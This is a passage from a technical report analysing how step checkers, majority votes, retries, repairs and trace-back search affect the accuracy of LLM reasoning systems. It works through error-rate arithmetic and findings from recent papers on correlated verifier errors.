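Relays in series pass current only if all of them are closed, as under the unanimity rule, while relays in parallel pass current if any is closed. Suppose each relay fails to close 20% of the time and is wrongly closed 40% of the time. Two in series wrongly pass current only 16% of the time, but fail to pass it 36% of the time. Two in parallel fail to pass current only 4% of the time, but wrongly pass it 64% of the time.

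Combining series and parallel connections can reduce both kinds of failure. Two series pairs connected in parallel make a four-relay circuit that fails to close 13% of the time when it should close, and closes 29% of the time when it should stay open. Replacing each relay with a copy of the whole circuit takes 16 relays and lowers these rates to 6% and 17%. Repeating the replacement takes 64 relays and lowers them to 1.3% and 5.4%.

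Moore and Shannon showed that enough relays, properly arranged, can make a circuit as reliable as desired, even if each relay is poor. The relays must fail independently and be more likely to close when they should than when they should not. For a step checker, the second condition is J > 0. If it holds, accepting a step when the share of accepting checks exceeds a threshold between e₊ and 1 − e₋ drives both error rates towards zero as the number of independent checks grows.

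### Majority votes by unreliable voters

In the relay example, the wiring that combines the contacts makes no errors of its own. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956) considers a harder problem in which the parts that combine the results can fail too. Gács (1986) describes von Neumann's model as one in which each component has a constant probability of failure.

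The basic part is a majority organ, which outputs the value that most of its inputs carry. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, explains why repeating a calculation and taking a vote is not enough. The components that take the vote are also unreliable, so the vote would have to be repeated too, as would the vote on those results.

A short calculation shows the limit this sets. If three independent inputs are each wrong with probability η, and the organ reverses its output with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

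ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the organ that takes the vote has an error rate ε below one half, voting cannot reduce the output's error rate below ε. Repeated rounds of voting can hold the output's error rate below one half only if ε is less than 1/6.

Shannon describes two schemes von Neumann used to deal with this. The first builds each part of the machine from three unreliable copies and some comparing devices. It holds the error at a fixed level that depends on the components, but the number of components grows exponentially with the size of the original machine. The second replaces every wire with a bundle of wires and reads the signal by checking whether nearly all or very few of them are active. Starting from majority organs that fail once in 200 operations, it reaches an error probability of 10⁻²⁰, but replaces each original component with 60,000.

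Lyons later examined computers made of three identical modules and a majority organ, and also allowed for imperfect voting circuits. In a modern reasoning system, a few lines of code can count verdicts with practically no error. But if a language model reads the separate verdicts and decides the overall one, it can introduce errors of its own, just as an imperfect voting circuit can.

### What a retry adds

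A circuit has to produce an output each time, so both kinds of failure are final. Five of the relays above in series would almost never be wrongly closed, but they would stay open 67% of the time when they should close, which would make them useless in most machines. A retry loop can use the same arrangement because a false reject only leads to another proposal.

The loop also gets a new candidate after each rejection, whereas the copies in a redundant circuit all work on the same input. Extra checks of a wrong step can only detect the error, but a retry can replace the step with a correct one. This helps only if attempts remain and the generator does not keep making the same error.

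In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55% of the time, and each check has e₋ = e₊ = 20%. If each answer must pass five checks and the solver retries after any failure, 99.9% of accepted answers are correct, and the process takes a few dozen calls to the solver and checker. Aksu estimates that a majority vote among the solver's own answers, without any checks, would need about 1,400 answers to reach 99.9%. That estimate uses a cautious bound, and the normal approximation gives about 950.

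### When the checks share a blind spot

All these results assume independent errors, but checks of the same step often fail together, especially if one model performs them all. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

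Even a small blind spot changes the results for unanimity. Suppose 2% of wrong steps pass every check, while the other 98% pass each check independently with probability 40%, as before. Correct steps still pass each check with probability 80%. A single check now has e₊ = 41.2%, close to the 40% in the original example.

| Unanimous checks | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Λ | Accuracy per accepted step | Accuracy predicted from one check, assuming independence |
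|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 41.2% | 1.9 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 51% | 8.3% | 6.2 | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.0% | 10.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 6 | 26% | 2.4% | 10.9 | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 2.0% | 5.3 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.8 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 18 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.9 | 47% | over 99.9% |

Λ peaks at about 10.9 with five or six checks and then falls. With 18 or more checks, Λ is below 1, and the loop is less accurate than with no checking.

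The extra checks stop helping because most of the wrong steps that remain are in the blind spot. After five checks, two thirds of the remaining wrong steps are in the blind spot. Overall, the remaining wrong steps pass a sixth check 79.95% of the time, just below the 80% for correct steps, so the sixth check makes almost no difference. After six checks, five sixths of the remaining wrong steps are in the blind spot, and the overall pass rate for wrong steps rises to 90%. A seventh check therefore removes a larger share of the correct steps than of the wrong ones.

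Requiring most of the checks to accept, instead of all, avoids this loss of correct steps. With 20 checks, requiring at least 14 to accept passes 91% of correct steps and 2.6% of wrong ones. This rule has a Λ of about 35 and an accuracy of 97%, while requiring all 20 to accept has a Λ of 0.6. But no threshold rule can raise Λ above 50, because every such rule accepts the 2% of wrong steps that pass every check.

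Shared errors on correct steps have the opposite effect. If the same 20% of correct steps failed every check and the other 80% passed every check, a unanimity rule would accept 80% of correct steps regardless of the number of checks. Λ would then rise towards 0.80/0.02 = 40 and never fall. This helps only if the generator can propose a correct step that passes, because otherwise the loop cannot advance correctly at that point.

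### Two models of correlated checks

Two recent papers treat this problem with the same basic idea, which is to give each candidate its own chance of passing a check.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* starts with independent checks and then relaxes the assumption. In the relaxed version, a correct candidate passes each check with a probability U, and a wrong one with a probability V, where U and V vary from candidate to candidate. Given the candidate, the checks are independent. For k unanimous checks, the combined likelihood ratio is

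Λ_k = (average of Uᵏ) / (average of Vᵏ).

If the checks are independent, these averages are (1 − e₋)ᵏ and e₊ᵏ. When V varies, the average of Vᵏ is larger than the kth power of the average V, because candidates with a high V contribute most to it. In the 2% example, V is 1 for 2% of wrong steps and 0.4 for the rest, and U is always 0.8.

As with a single check, each attempt must draw a fresh candidate. The paper also gives an even more general result that allows the checks of one candidate to depend on each other in any way. One can treat the whole batch of checks as a single checker, measure how often it accepts correct steps and how often it accepts wrong ones, and put those two rates into the ordinary accuracy formula.

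Han shows that if correct answers always pass and V varies at all, each extra check adds less evidence than the one before. A prediction that assumes the checks are independent is therefore accurate for the first check but too optimistic after that. When V follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the error rate falls as a power of the number of checks instead of exponentially.

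In one of Han's examples, half the answers are correct, wrong answers pass a check 30% of the time on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, 1.8% of accepted answers are wrong. Treating the checks as independent gives 0.0006%, about 3,000 times too low.

Han also covers checks that reject some correct answers. Whether more checks eventually help depends on whether answers that pass almost every time are more common among correct answers or wrong ones. If they are more common among wrong ones, accuracy rises at first and then falls, even if the average check is informative. In an example where correct answers pass 67% of the time on average and wrong ones 30%, accuracy is 69% with one check, 79% with five and 62% with twenty. If every correct answer has the same chance of passing, below 100%, while some wrong answers pass almost always,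 adding enough checks always lowers accuracy, as in the 2% example.

False rejects in a retry loop reduce the accuracy of what the loop returns, as well as throughput. In Han's formula, a lower acceptance rate for correct answers lowers the odds of correctness, which conflicts with Han's statement elsewhere that false rejects reduce only throughput. In the table above, going from six to ten checks slightly reduces the share of wrong steps accepted, from 2.4% to 2.0%, but accuracy drops from 92% to 84% because the checks reject so many more correct steps.

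Han's figures come from calculation and simulation, not from real checkers' verdicts. The model also describes a whole population of answers, so the earlier warning about pooled rates applies.

### When a majority of judges accepts more wrong answers

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the checks already have to accept or reject a particular answer. If a wrong answer has a 75% chance of passing each check, a majority of many independent checks will almost always accept it.

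Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives two conditions under which a majority vote over repeated runs of a checker is safe to use. The checker's chance of accepting must be either at most 1/3 or at least 2/3 on every item, and the runs must be independent. The chance that the majority of N runs differs from the checker's more likely verdict is then at most e^(−N/18), so 83 runs are enough to bring it below 1%. Lu notes that repeated agreement does not show that this verdict is correct, which needs separate evidence. Correlated calls to a model judge violate the independence condition.

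According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a majority vote over several checks lowers the accuracy of a loop with unlimited attempts exactly when it lowers Λ. This happens when, compared with a single check, the vote multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers.

Majority voting can accept more wrong answers and still raise accuracy, if it also accepts enough additional correct ones. Suppose that μ = 0.4, and that 60% of wrong answers pass each check 75% of the time, while the other 40% pass only 5% of the time. One check accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a majority vote over very many checks accepts 60%. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, voting cannot accept more of them, and accuracy falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer passes each check 60% of the time, voting accepts nearly all of them, and accuracy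 rises from 46% to 53%.

The paper tested the condition on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict from nine calls, as in the GPQA test described earlier. Because there were only eight judges, the nine calls always used at least one judge more than once.

| | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
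|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | rose from 50.7% to 53.4% | fell by a quarter |
| Acceptance of correct answers | rose from 93.1% to 95.5% | rose by 7% of its earlier value |
| Questions on which the accuracy ceiling fell | 61% | at most 14% |
| Average accuracy ceiling | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |

On MATH500, false accepts rose by 5.2% in relative terms and correct accepts by 2.6%, so pooled Λ fell from 1.84 to 1.79. If the nine verdicts had been independent given correctness, the same single-check rates would have raised Λ slightly, to about 1.93. The difference comes from errors the judges shared. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

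The practical harm on MATH500 was small. The share of questions answered correctly changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of candidate answers. On GPQA, the majority helped more as the number of candidates increased. The gain was 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with sixteen and, as mentioned earlier, 4.8 with 64.

Extra checks also use resources that could go toward generating more answers. When each judge call used as many resources as generating an answer, always making nine calls per answer fell short of the best possible allocation by 1.7 points on MATH500 and by 3.8 points on GPQA, where the extra verdicts were informative.

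These results are for majority votes by judges on complete answers, so they do not show how well requiring unanimity would work on reasoning steps. However, wrong answers that most judges accept are a problem for both rules.

### Finding and reducing shared errors

Aksu measures the redundancy of a vote by its effective number of voters, k/[1 + (k − 1)γ], where k is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between any two of them. At γ = 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as stable as that of ten independent voters. Han cites a panel of nine judges from seven model families that provided only about as much information as two independent votes, which would correspond to a γ of about 0.44.

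However, the average correlation can be small even when the checker has a blind spot. Han suggests collecting two verdicts on each of many wrong answers, estimating their correlation, and, if the correlation is small, treating extra checks as an easy way to gain reliability. In the 2% example, the correlation is only 0.03. A beta distribution fitted to those pairs of verdicts would predict a Λ of about 175 for ten unanimous checks, but the true value is 5.3.

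More verdicts per wrong step give a better test. In the 2% example, if each of 1,000 wrong steps gets ten checks, about 20 steps will pass all ten, compared with an expected 0.1 or so without the blind spot. The sample also has to be large, since 100 wrong steps have a 13% chance of including none from the blind spot. As with any estimate of e₊, the sample should consist of the generator's own wrong steps.

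Han's main practical advice is to use checks that fail for different reasons, such as a model from another family, a calculation by a program or a different source of evidence. Suppose two kinds of check each have the error rates of the 2% example, but their blind spots are unrelated. Five unanimous checks of one kind have a Λ of 10.9. Replacing one of the five with the other kind raises Λ to 17.6, and replacing two raises it to 22.4, with no increase in false rejects. The difference is much larger with ten checks, where Λ is 5.3 if all are of one kind and 119 if there are five of each.

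## Testing whether an extra error of one kind can help

The strict checker and the unanimous vote gained accuracy because they accepted fewer wrong steps, even though they rejected more correct ones. A stronger claim is that accuracy can improve when one error rate rises and the other stays the same. This never happens in the basic retry loop, but it can happen in processes that break that loop's assumptions. One can test for this by comparing how often the process succeeds after accepting a step with how often it succeeds after rejecting the same step.

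### The accept-minus-reject test

The test applies to one state of the process and one step that the generator sometimes proposes there. The state includes everything that can affect what follows, such as the work so far, the number of attempts left and any rejected steps that the generator can see. S_acc is the probability of a correct final answer after the checker accepts the step, and S_rej is the probability after the checker rejects it.

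Suppose the checker's chance of accepting this step in this state rises by a small amount ε, and nothing else changes. Each time the generator proposes the step there, the checker has a chance ε of accepting it where it would previously have rejected it. Each such switch changes the probability of success from S_rej to S_acc. If the generator proposes the step in that state N times per run on average, then

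change in end-to-end accuracy ≈ ε × N × (S_acc − S_rej).

The approximation ignores runs with two or more switches, which are very rare when ε is small. If the process is certain to end, the formula is exact for a change of any size when N comes from the new checker and both success probabilities come from the old one.

This result follows from the general model in the appendix of Yu and colleagues' paper, where each combination of state and step has its own rejection probability. They write equations for the accuracy from each state, but call the general relationship between checking ability and accuracy intractable. The test gives only the direction in which accuracy moves, without solving those equations.

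N cannot be negative, so whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the sign of S_acc − S_rej. An error rate covers many steps in many states, and the effect of raising it is the sum of the effects on each. If S_acc − S_rej is never negative for a correct step and never positive for a wrong one, no increase in either error rate can raise accuracy, whichever steps the extra errors fall on. Because the exact version uses the old checker's success probabilities, this also holds for large increases and for increases in both rates at once.

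The basic retry loop passes this test. Take the earlier example (μ = 0.8, e₋ = 10%, e₊ = 30%) with a single step and unlimited attempts. A rejection returns the process to the same state, so S_rej is 92.3% whether the proposed step is correct or wrong. Accepting a correct step raises the probability of success by 7.7 points, to 100%, and accepting a wrong one lowers it by 92.3 points, to zero. One false accept thus lowers the probability of success 12 times as much as one false reject. But correct proposals are four times as common as wrong ones, so adding a percentage point to e₊ lowers accuracy only three times as much as adding a point to e₋ (0.24 points against 0.08).

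In a real system, one can estimate the difference by saving the state, forcing an acceptance in some runs and a rejection in others, and comparing how often each group ends correctly. If the true success probabilities are 30% and 60%, 100 runs of each kind give an estimate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

### Correct steps that lead to a hard route

After a correct step, a correct answer is still reachable but may be unlikely. Suppose 40% of proposed steps start an easy route that later succeeds 90% of the time, 40% start a hard route that later succeeds 30% of the time, and 20% are wrong. If the process has unlimited attempts at this step and the checker makes no errors on it, the checker accepts easy-route and hard-route steps equally often, and accuracy is 60%.

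Now suppose the checker starts rejecting half of the hard-route steps. These steps are correct, so e₋ rises from 0 to 25%, while e₊ stays at 0. Out of every 100 proposals, the checker accepts 40 easy-route steps and 20 hard-route steps. Accuracy rises to (40 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3)/60, or 70%.

The test gives the same result. After accepting a hard-route step, the process succeeds 30% of the time. After rejecting one, it returns to the same state and succeeds 60% of the time under the old checker. Accepting the step therefore lowers the chance of success by 30 points, even though the step is correct. With the new checker, the generator proposes a hard-route step 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 times per run. The chance of accepting each of these steps is 0.5 lower than before, so accuracy changes by −0.5 × 0.67 × (−0.3) = 0.10, a gain of 10 points.

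The benefit depends on which correct steps the checker rejects, as the table shows.

| Correct steps rejected | e₋ | Accuracy | Attempts at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Half of the easy-route steps | 25% | 50% | 1.67 |
| A random quarter of all correct steps | 25% | 60% | 1.67 |
| Half of the hard-route steps | 25% | 70% | 1.67 |
| All of the hard-route steps | 50% | 90% | 2.5 |

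Three checkers in the table have the same e₋ and the same e₊, but their accuracies are 50%, 60% and 70%. When correct steps differ in value, the two error rates alone no longer determine accuracy.

The routes might differ only in length. At μ = 0.8, the lenient checker gives 95% accuracy per accepted step, so a route with two steps left succeeds 90% of the time and one with 23 steps left succeeds 31%. If later checks never accepted a wrong step, the generator always had some chance of a correct next step, and attempts were unlimited, both routes would eventually succeed. Rejecting the longer one would then change only how long the process takes.

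Definitions of step correctness usually leave this difference out. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it, even if the generator would rarely find that solution. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses checkers that judge whether each step follows from the previous ones. They point out that their formal model does not require progress towards an answer. Their results on improving weak generators assume that the generator has a fixed minimum chance of producing a correct next step after every correct partial solution. They note that this assumption fits best when the standard of correctness includes progress as well as logic.

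Some checkers do estimate progress. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there. It warns that training process reward models on estimates of later success mixes the two purposes and may limit performance. The test for whether to retry, however, compares an estimate of later success with the chance of success after a rejection. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a similar comparison in Setlur and colleagues' "process advantage verifiers", which combine an estimate of later success with a term for the improvement over the previous step.

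The comparison changes as attempts run out. If a rejection on the last attempt means failure, S_rej is zero, so the checker should accept even a hard-route step. With two attempts left, accepting every correct step gives 57.6% accuracy, while rejecting hard-route steps on the first attempt and accepting them on the second gives 64.8%.

### Errors that later steps can repair

In the basic model, an attempt always fails once the checker accepts a wrong step. Suppose instead that a later step repairs an accepted error 30% of the time. Here a step is "wrong" if it contains an error, as in many labelled data sets. Under the strict definition used so far, a repairable step would not be wrong, because the attempt can still reach a correct answer after it.

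Suppose the process has one attempt at the step, μ = 0.5 and e₋ = 0, and a rejection means failure. With e₊ = 0, only the correct half of the proposals lead to a correct answer, so accuracy is 50%. If e₊ rises to 40%, the checker also accepts 40% of the incorrect proposals, which make up 20% of all proposals. Later steps repair 30% of those, so accuracy rises by 6 points to 56%.

In the test, accepting a wrong step leaves a 30% chance of success (S_acc), while correctly rejecting it means giving up, so S_rej is zero. The gain from false accepts therefore comes from the cap on attempts, and allowing more attempts removes that gain.

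| Attempts allowed | e₊ = 0 | e₊ = 40% | e₊ = 0, but accept anything on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| 2 | 75% | 73% | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 91% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 100% |

A second attempt is enough to reverse the result. With e₊ = 0, a process that rejects its first proposal still has a 50% chance of success, above the 30% chance of repair. With unlimited attempts, the success probability after a rejection is the average success probability of accepted steps. That average cannot be below 30%, because accepted wrong steps succeed 30% of the time and accepted correct ones always do. S_acc − S_rej is therefore never positive for a wrong step, so a higher e₊ cannot help. The last column shows that repairs are better used by accepting errors only when no attempts remain.

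Measured repair rates vary widely. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. Three DeepSeek-R1 models reached the right final answer without visibly correcting the mistake on 55–78% of school problems and 41–59% of competition problems. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, recovered with a visible correction on 43% of school problems and 82% of competition problems, and reached the right answer without one on another 20% and 11%, respectively.

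The models rarely repaired their own mistakes in the same way. The results of Phan and colleagues imply that when a model's own reasoning ended in a wrong answer, its final answer was right at most 11% of the time. The highest recovery rate they report is 1.9%, but that is a share of all questions, most of which involved no error. The 11% understates repair because it leaves out errors that a model fixed before its reasoning ended. Still, planted mistakes may be easier for a model to notice than its own, so they are a poor basis for estimating the value of a false accept.

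*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures recovery from failures that occurred during normal reasoning. After at least one detected failure, models trained for extended reasoning answered 23.0% of VisualPuzzles questions correctly, and instruction-following models answered 24.5% of LogiQA2 questions correctly. These figures are near the 30% assumed above, although the detected failures may differ from the errors a step checker would miss. At such rates, accepting a known error makes sense only if rejecting it leaves an even smaller chance of success.

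### Retries that get worse after a rejection

A rejection can also make the next proposal worse, for example because the generator receives the rejected step as input and repeats it. Suppose μ is 0.8 on the first attempt and 0.2 on every later one, and the checker has e₋ = 30% and e₊ = 20%. On the first attempt, the checker accepts a correct step with probability 0.56, accepts a wrong one with probability 0.04 and rejects with probability 0.40. After a first rejection, the step the checker finally accepts is correct with probability 0.14/(0.14 + 0.16), or 47%. Overall accuracy is 0.56 + 0.40 × 0.47, or about 75%.

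Without a checker, accuracy would be 80%. The checker therefore lowers accuracy, even though e₋ + e₊ is 0.5, below the limit of 1 that applies when retries are as good as first attempts.

Raising either error rate alone still lowers accuracy. On the first attempt, accepting a correct step gives 100% success and accepting a wrong one gives zero, while rejecting either gives 47%. A false reject therefore lowers success by 53 points and a false accept by 47. If μ had stayed at 0.8, the drops would have been 6.7 and 93.3 points. With worse retries, the false reject becomes slightly more harmful than the false accept.

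If μ drops after a rejection, the lenient checker can become better than the strict one, even with unlimited attempts. For example, if μ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a step ends correctly 87% of the time with the lenient checker and 82% with the strict one. The strict checker is better only if μ stays above about 0.4 on later attempts.

The condition from Yu and colleagues quoted earlier, e₋/[k(1 − μ)] + e₊ < 1, is sufficient for checking to help when retries get worse. Here k is 0.25, because the chance of a correct acceptance falls from 0.56 to 0.14. The left side is 6.2, well above 1, so the condition gives no guarantee. With e₊ at 20%, it would require e₋ to be below 4%, but the checker breaks even at e₋ = 20%. The condition is this strict partly because its proof doesn't count recoveries after a false reject.

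A falling success rate does not by itself show that rejections do harm, because the problems left after a rejection are harder on average, as in the earlier mixes of easy and hard problems. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, models this selection effect by giving each task its own fixed success probability. If every success ends the attempts, a failure lowers the average success probability of the remaining tasks from m to

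m − variance/(1 − m),

where the variance measures how much success probabilities differ between the remaining tasks. A coding agent in Huang's data solved 59.7% of 500 software tasks on its first attempt, but only 16% of the unsolved ones on the second, 7% on the third and 5% on the fourth. Huang calculated these results by averaging over different orders of the same recorded runs, so one failure could not have affected the next attempt. The whole decline comes from differences between tasks.

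If e₋ + e₊ is at most 1 and the rates stay constant on each problem, checking does no harm on any single problem, so selection of this kind cannot make a checker worse than no checker on average. With the error rates above, selection alone could lower the average μ from 0.8 after one rejection, but not below 0.6. A fall to 0.2 would mean the rejections themselves were making the generator worse.

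The two causes also need different remedies. When a problem is hard for one generator, another may do better. *RetryRoute* (2026) reports that after one image-editing model failed a request, its second attempt passed 14.3% of the time, while an attempt by a different model passed 43.6% of the time. When the rejected work misleads the generator, a system can retry without showing it that work.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found strong evidence of the second effect in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. They gave each of two models difficult theorems it had already failed to prove, and allowed four new attempts per theorem. When told only that an earlier attempt had failed, the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-27B proved 33 of 167 theorems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised model, proved 35 of 137. When the models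 could also see their failed proofs, they proved 18 and 14 respectively.

Alongside the loss, Qwen reproduced its failed proof in 17% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. When Li and Li showed the models a failed proof of a different theorem instead, copying nearly disappeared, and Qwen solved 42 problems and DeepSeek-Prover 33. Much of Qwen's loss came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used an outdated version of the Lean language, so the size of that loss may not carry over to other tasks.

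A false reject can also lead to a false accept. Balcan and colleagues construct a theoretical case in which wrongly rejecting an early step makes the generator draw from a different set of proposals, one of which contains an error that almost never appeared in the checker's training data. Measuring e₊ only on first attempts would miss this kind of false accept.

### Rewriting a rejected step

The earlier break-even condition for rewriting loops comes from a formula by Dastidar for step accuracy after one round. With R for the repair rate (Dastidar's "fix rate") and B for the damage rate ("breakage rate"), step accuracy is

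μ(1 − e₋B) + (1 − μ)(1 − e₊)R.

The first term covers correct steps that stay correct, and the second covers errors that the loop catches and fixes. With μ = 0.8 and R = B = 0.5, one round with the lenient checker raises step accuracy from 80% to 86%, while one round with the strict checker lowers it to 69.5%. The strict checker catches slightly more errors, but it sends half of the correct steps to be rewritten, and half of those rewrites are wrong.

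By the accept-minus-reject test, a false reject lowers the chance of a correct answer by B, and a false accept lowers it by R. As long as B and R are both positive, raising either error rate alone lowers accuracy. In this example B and R are equal, so accuracy after one round is 90% minus half the overall error rate. Ranking the two checkers by overall error rate therefore gives the correct order here, though it gave the wrong order for a retry loop with unlimited attempts.

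According to Hegde, replacing flagged answers helps only if the share that are wrong exceeds B/(R + B). In the example, this break-even share is 50%. The lenient checker is above it, since 80% of the steps it rejects are wrong, while the strict checker is below it at 32%.

The threshold is much higher when rewrites are poor. In Hegde's experiment, retries damaged 74.6% of flagged correct answers. With that damage rate and the low repair rate quoted earlier, at least 86% of the flags had to be right for retries to help, and the detector only just achieved this. Of 540 flagged answers, retries repaired 58 and damaged 50, a net gain of eight correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions. With the same repair and damage rates, the lenient checker would slightly lower a step accuracy of 80%.

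Repeating the rounds enlarges the difference between checkers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) describes self-correction by the chance that a right answer stays right and the chance that a wrong one becomes right. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats both as constant and extends the calculation to many rounds. In Dastidar's notation, if every round checks the step again, whether or not the checker accepted it before, the odds that it is correct approach

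(1 − e₊)/e₋ × R/B.

The starting accuracy μ does not affect the limit. With R = B, step accuracy approaches 94% for the lenient checker and 66% for the strict one. Unlike in a retry loop, accuracy in this loop depends on how much more often the checker rejects wrong steps than correct ones.

With R = B = 0.5, the strict checker gives higher accuracy if the process rechecks each rewrite and stops at the first acceptance. At these values, a rewritten step is correct half the time whether or not the original was, so rewriting amounts to retrying with μ reduced to 0.5. Accuracy is 93.6% with the strict checker and 92.5% with the lenient one. The strict checker's disadvantage after one round comes mainly from using the rewritten steps without rechecking them.

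Dastidar applied the model to a commercial system that edits spreadsheets. A small trained checker compared the recalculated cells with the instructions for 397 tasks. It flagged 8 of the 40 wrong results, and the system fixed 6 of them. It flagged none of the 357 correct results, so the test could not measure how often the system breaks correct results that are flagged. In this report's terms, e₊ was 80% and e₋ was zero. The loop still raised accuracy by 1.5 points because it fixed some wrong results and left the correct ones unchanged.

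The estimates come from few cases, so the 95% intervals are wide: about 9% to 36% for the catch rate, 1 − e₊, and about 35% to 97% for the fix rate. The study is also a company's evaluation of its own product. Dastidar estimates that a better catch rate could add up to 8 points, but at the measured fix rate, catching all 40 errors would add only 6. When the large model that had edited the spreadsheet also checked it, the number of fixed tasks fell from 6 to 2, in a single run.

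Experiments comparing rewriting with a fresh retry do not show that rewriting is generally better. In the Lean study, adding the compiler's error message to the failed proof raised the number of problems Qwen solved from 18 to 40, but left DeepSeek-Prover at 12. When asked for a correct proof with no mention of the failure, Qwen solved 45 and DeepSeek-Prover solved 34. In longer runs of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model, repair with error messages succeeded in 44.5% of Qwen's runs, compared with an estimated 62.8% for fresh retries. That difference could be due to chance. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 24.5% and 75.3%.

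In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models one further attempt at programming tasks after a rejection. Ornith 1.5 9B solved 59.7% of the 72 tasks with a fresh attempt and 52.8% with a repair. Gemma 4 E4B solved 62.5% and 63.9%, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

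The checks in Rykhtik's experiment rejected no correct programs, so each additional solved task came from a retry that corrected a wrong program. The counts imply that fresh attempts fixed 6 of Ornith's 18 rejected programs and repairs fixed 1. Of Gemma's 23 rejected programs, fresh attempts fixed 5 and repairs fixed 6. False accepts also limited accuracy, because an accepted wrong program never gets a second attempt. Even if every retry had succeeded, Ornith could have solved only 76.4% of the tasks and Gemma 87.5%.

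## Allowing the process to undo earlier steps

Unlike a plain retry loop, trace-back search can recover from a false accept. After m failed attempts at a state, it undoes the step that led there. The undone step then counts as a failed attempt at the earlier state. If that was the earlier state's last attempt, the search undoes another step, and so on back to the start.

For example, when multiplying 37 × 24 with m = 2, the checker might wrongly accept 37 × 20 + 128 on the first attempt. If it then rejects the next two proposals, the process returns to 37 × 24 + 0 with one attempt left. A correct second proposal, 37 × 20 + 148, can still lead to the correct answer, 888.

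The process can also undo a correct step if the checker rejects m proposals in a row on the right path. So whether trace-back helps depends on how much more often the checker rejects steps on a wrong path than on the right one.

### Calculating the accuracy

Yu and colleagues describe this difference with two rejection rates:

- f is the chance that the checker rejects a step proposed on a wrong path;
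- α is the chance that it rejects a step proposed on the right path, which equals μe₋ + (1 − μ)(1 − e₊). This is the r of the earlier formulas.

One number is enough for wrong paths because every step on a wrong path leads to another wrong state. As before, a = μ(1 − e₋) is the chance of accepting a correct step on the right path, and c = (1 − μ)e₊ is the chance of accepting a wrong step.

An attempt fails if the checker rejects it at once, or if the checker accepts it and the process later undoes it. Let R(n) be the chance that an attempt fails in either way at a right-path state with n steps left, and let W(n) be the same chance at a wrong-path state. The process undoes an accepted step when all m attempts at the next state fail, so

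R(n) = α + a × R(n − 1)ᵐ + c × W(n − 1)ᵐ

W(n) = f + (1 − f) × W(n − 1)ᵐ.

Both start from R(0) = W(0) = 0, because a finished answer is final. The accuracy for n steps is the product of n factors, one for each number of remaining steps t from 1 to n:

a × [1 − R(t)ᵐ] / [1 − R(t)].

If every attempt at the first state fails, the process gives no answer, which counts as a failure.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the formulas with μ = 0.8, e₋ = 30% and e₊ = 20%. These values give a = 0.56, c = 0.04 and α = 0.4, and a plain retry loop is 93.3% accurate per step. The table shows what trace-back adds for m = 4. In a long chain, each further step multiplies the accuracy by the long-run factor.

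| | Long-run factor | 1 step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 0.933 | 93% | 50% | 25% |
| Trace-back, f = 0.2 | 0.932 | 91% | 48% | 24% |
| Trace-back, f = 0.4 | 0.933 | 91% | 49% | 24% |
| Trace-back, f = 0.6 | 0.946 | 91% | 54% | 31% |
| Trace-back, f = 0.8 | 1.000 | 91% | 77% | 76% |

At f = 0.8, accuracy levels off at about 76% as the chain gets longer. About 5% of long runs give up at the first state, and the other 19% end in a wrong answer. Most of those wrong answers come from errors near the end. The process undoes the error from a false accept 96% of the time when ten steps remain, but only 41% of the time when one step remains.

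### When tracing back beats plain retries

The second part of Theorem 1 in Yu and colleagues says that, for long enough problems, trace-back search is more accurate than plain retries exactly when

f > α and m > 1/(1 − α).

In the example, this means f must be above 0.4 and m must be at least 2. A checker that rejects many correct steps has a high α, which makes the first condition harder to meet. At μ = 0.8, α is 20% for the lenient checker from the earlier sections and 59% for the strict one. The strict checker therefore has to reject at least three in five wrong-path steps for undoing steps to help.

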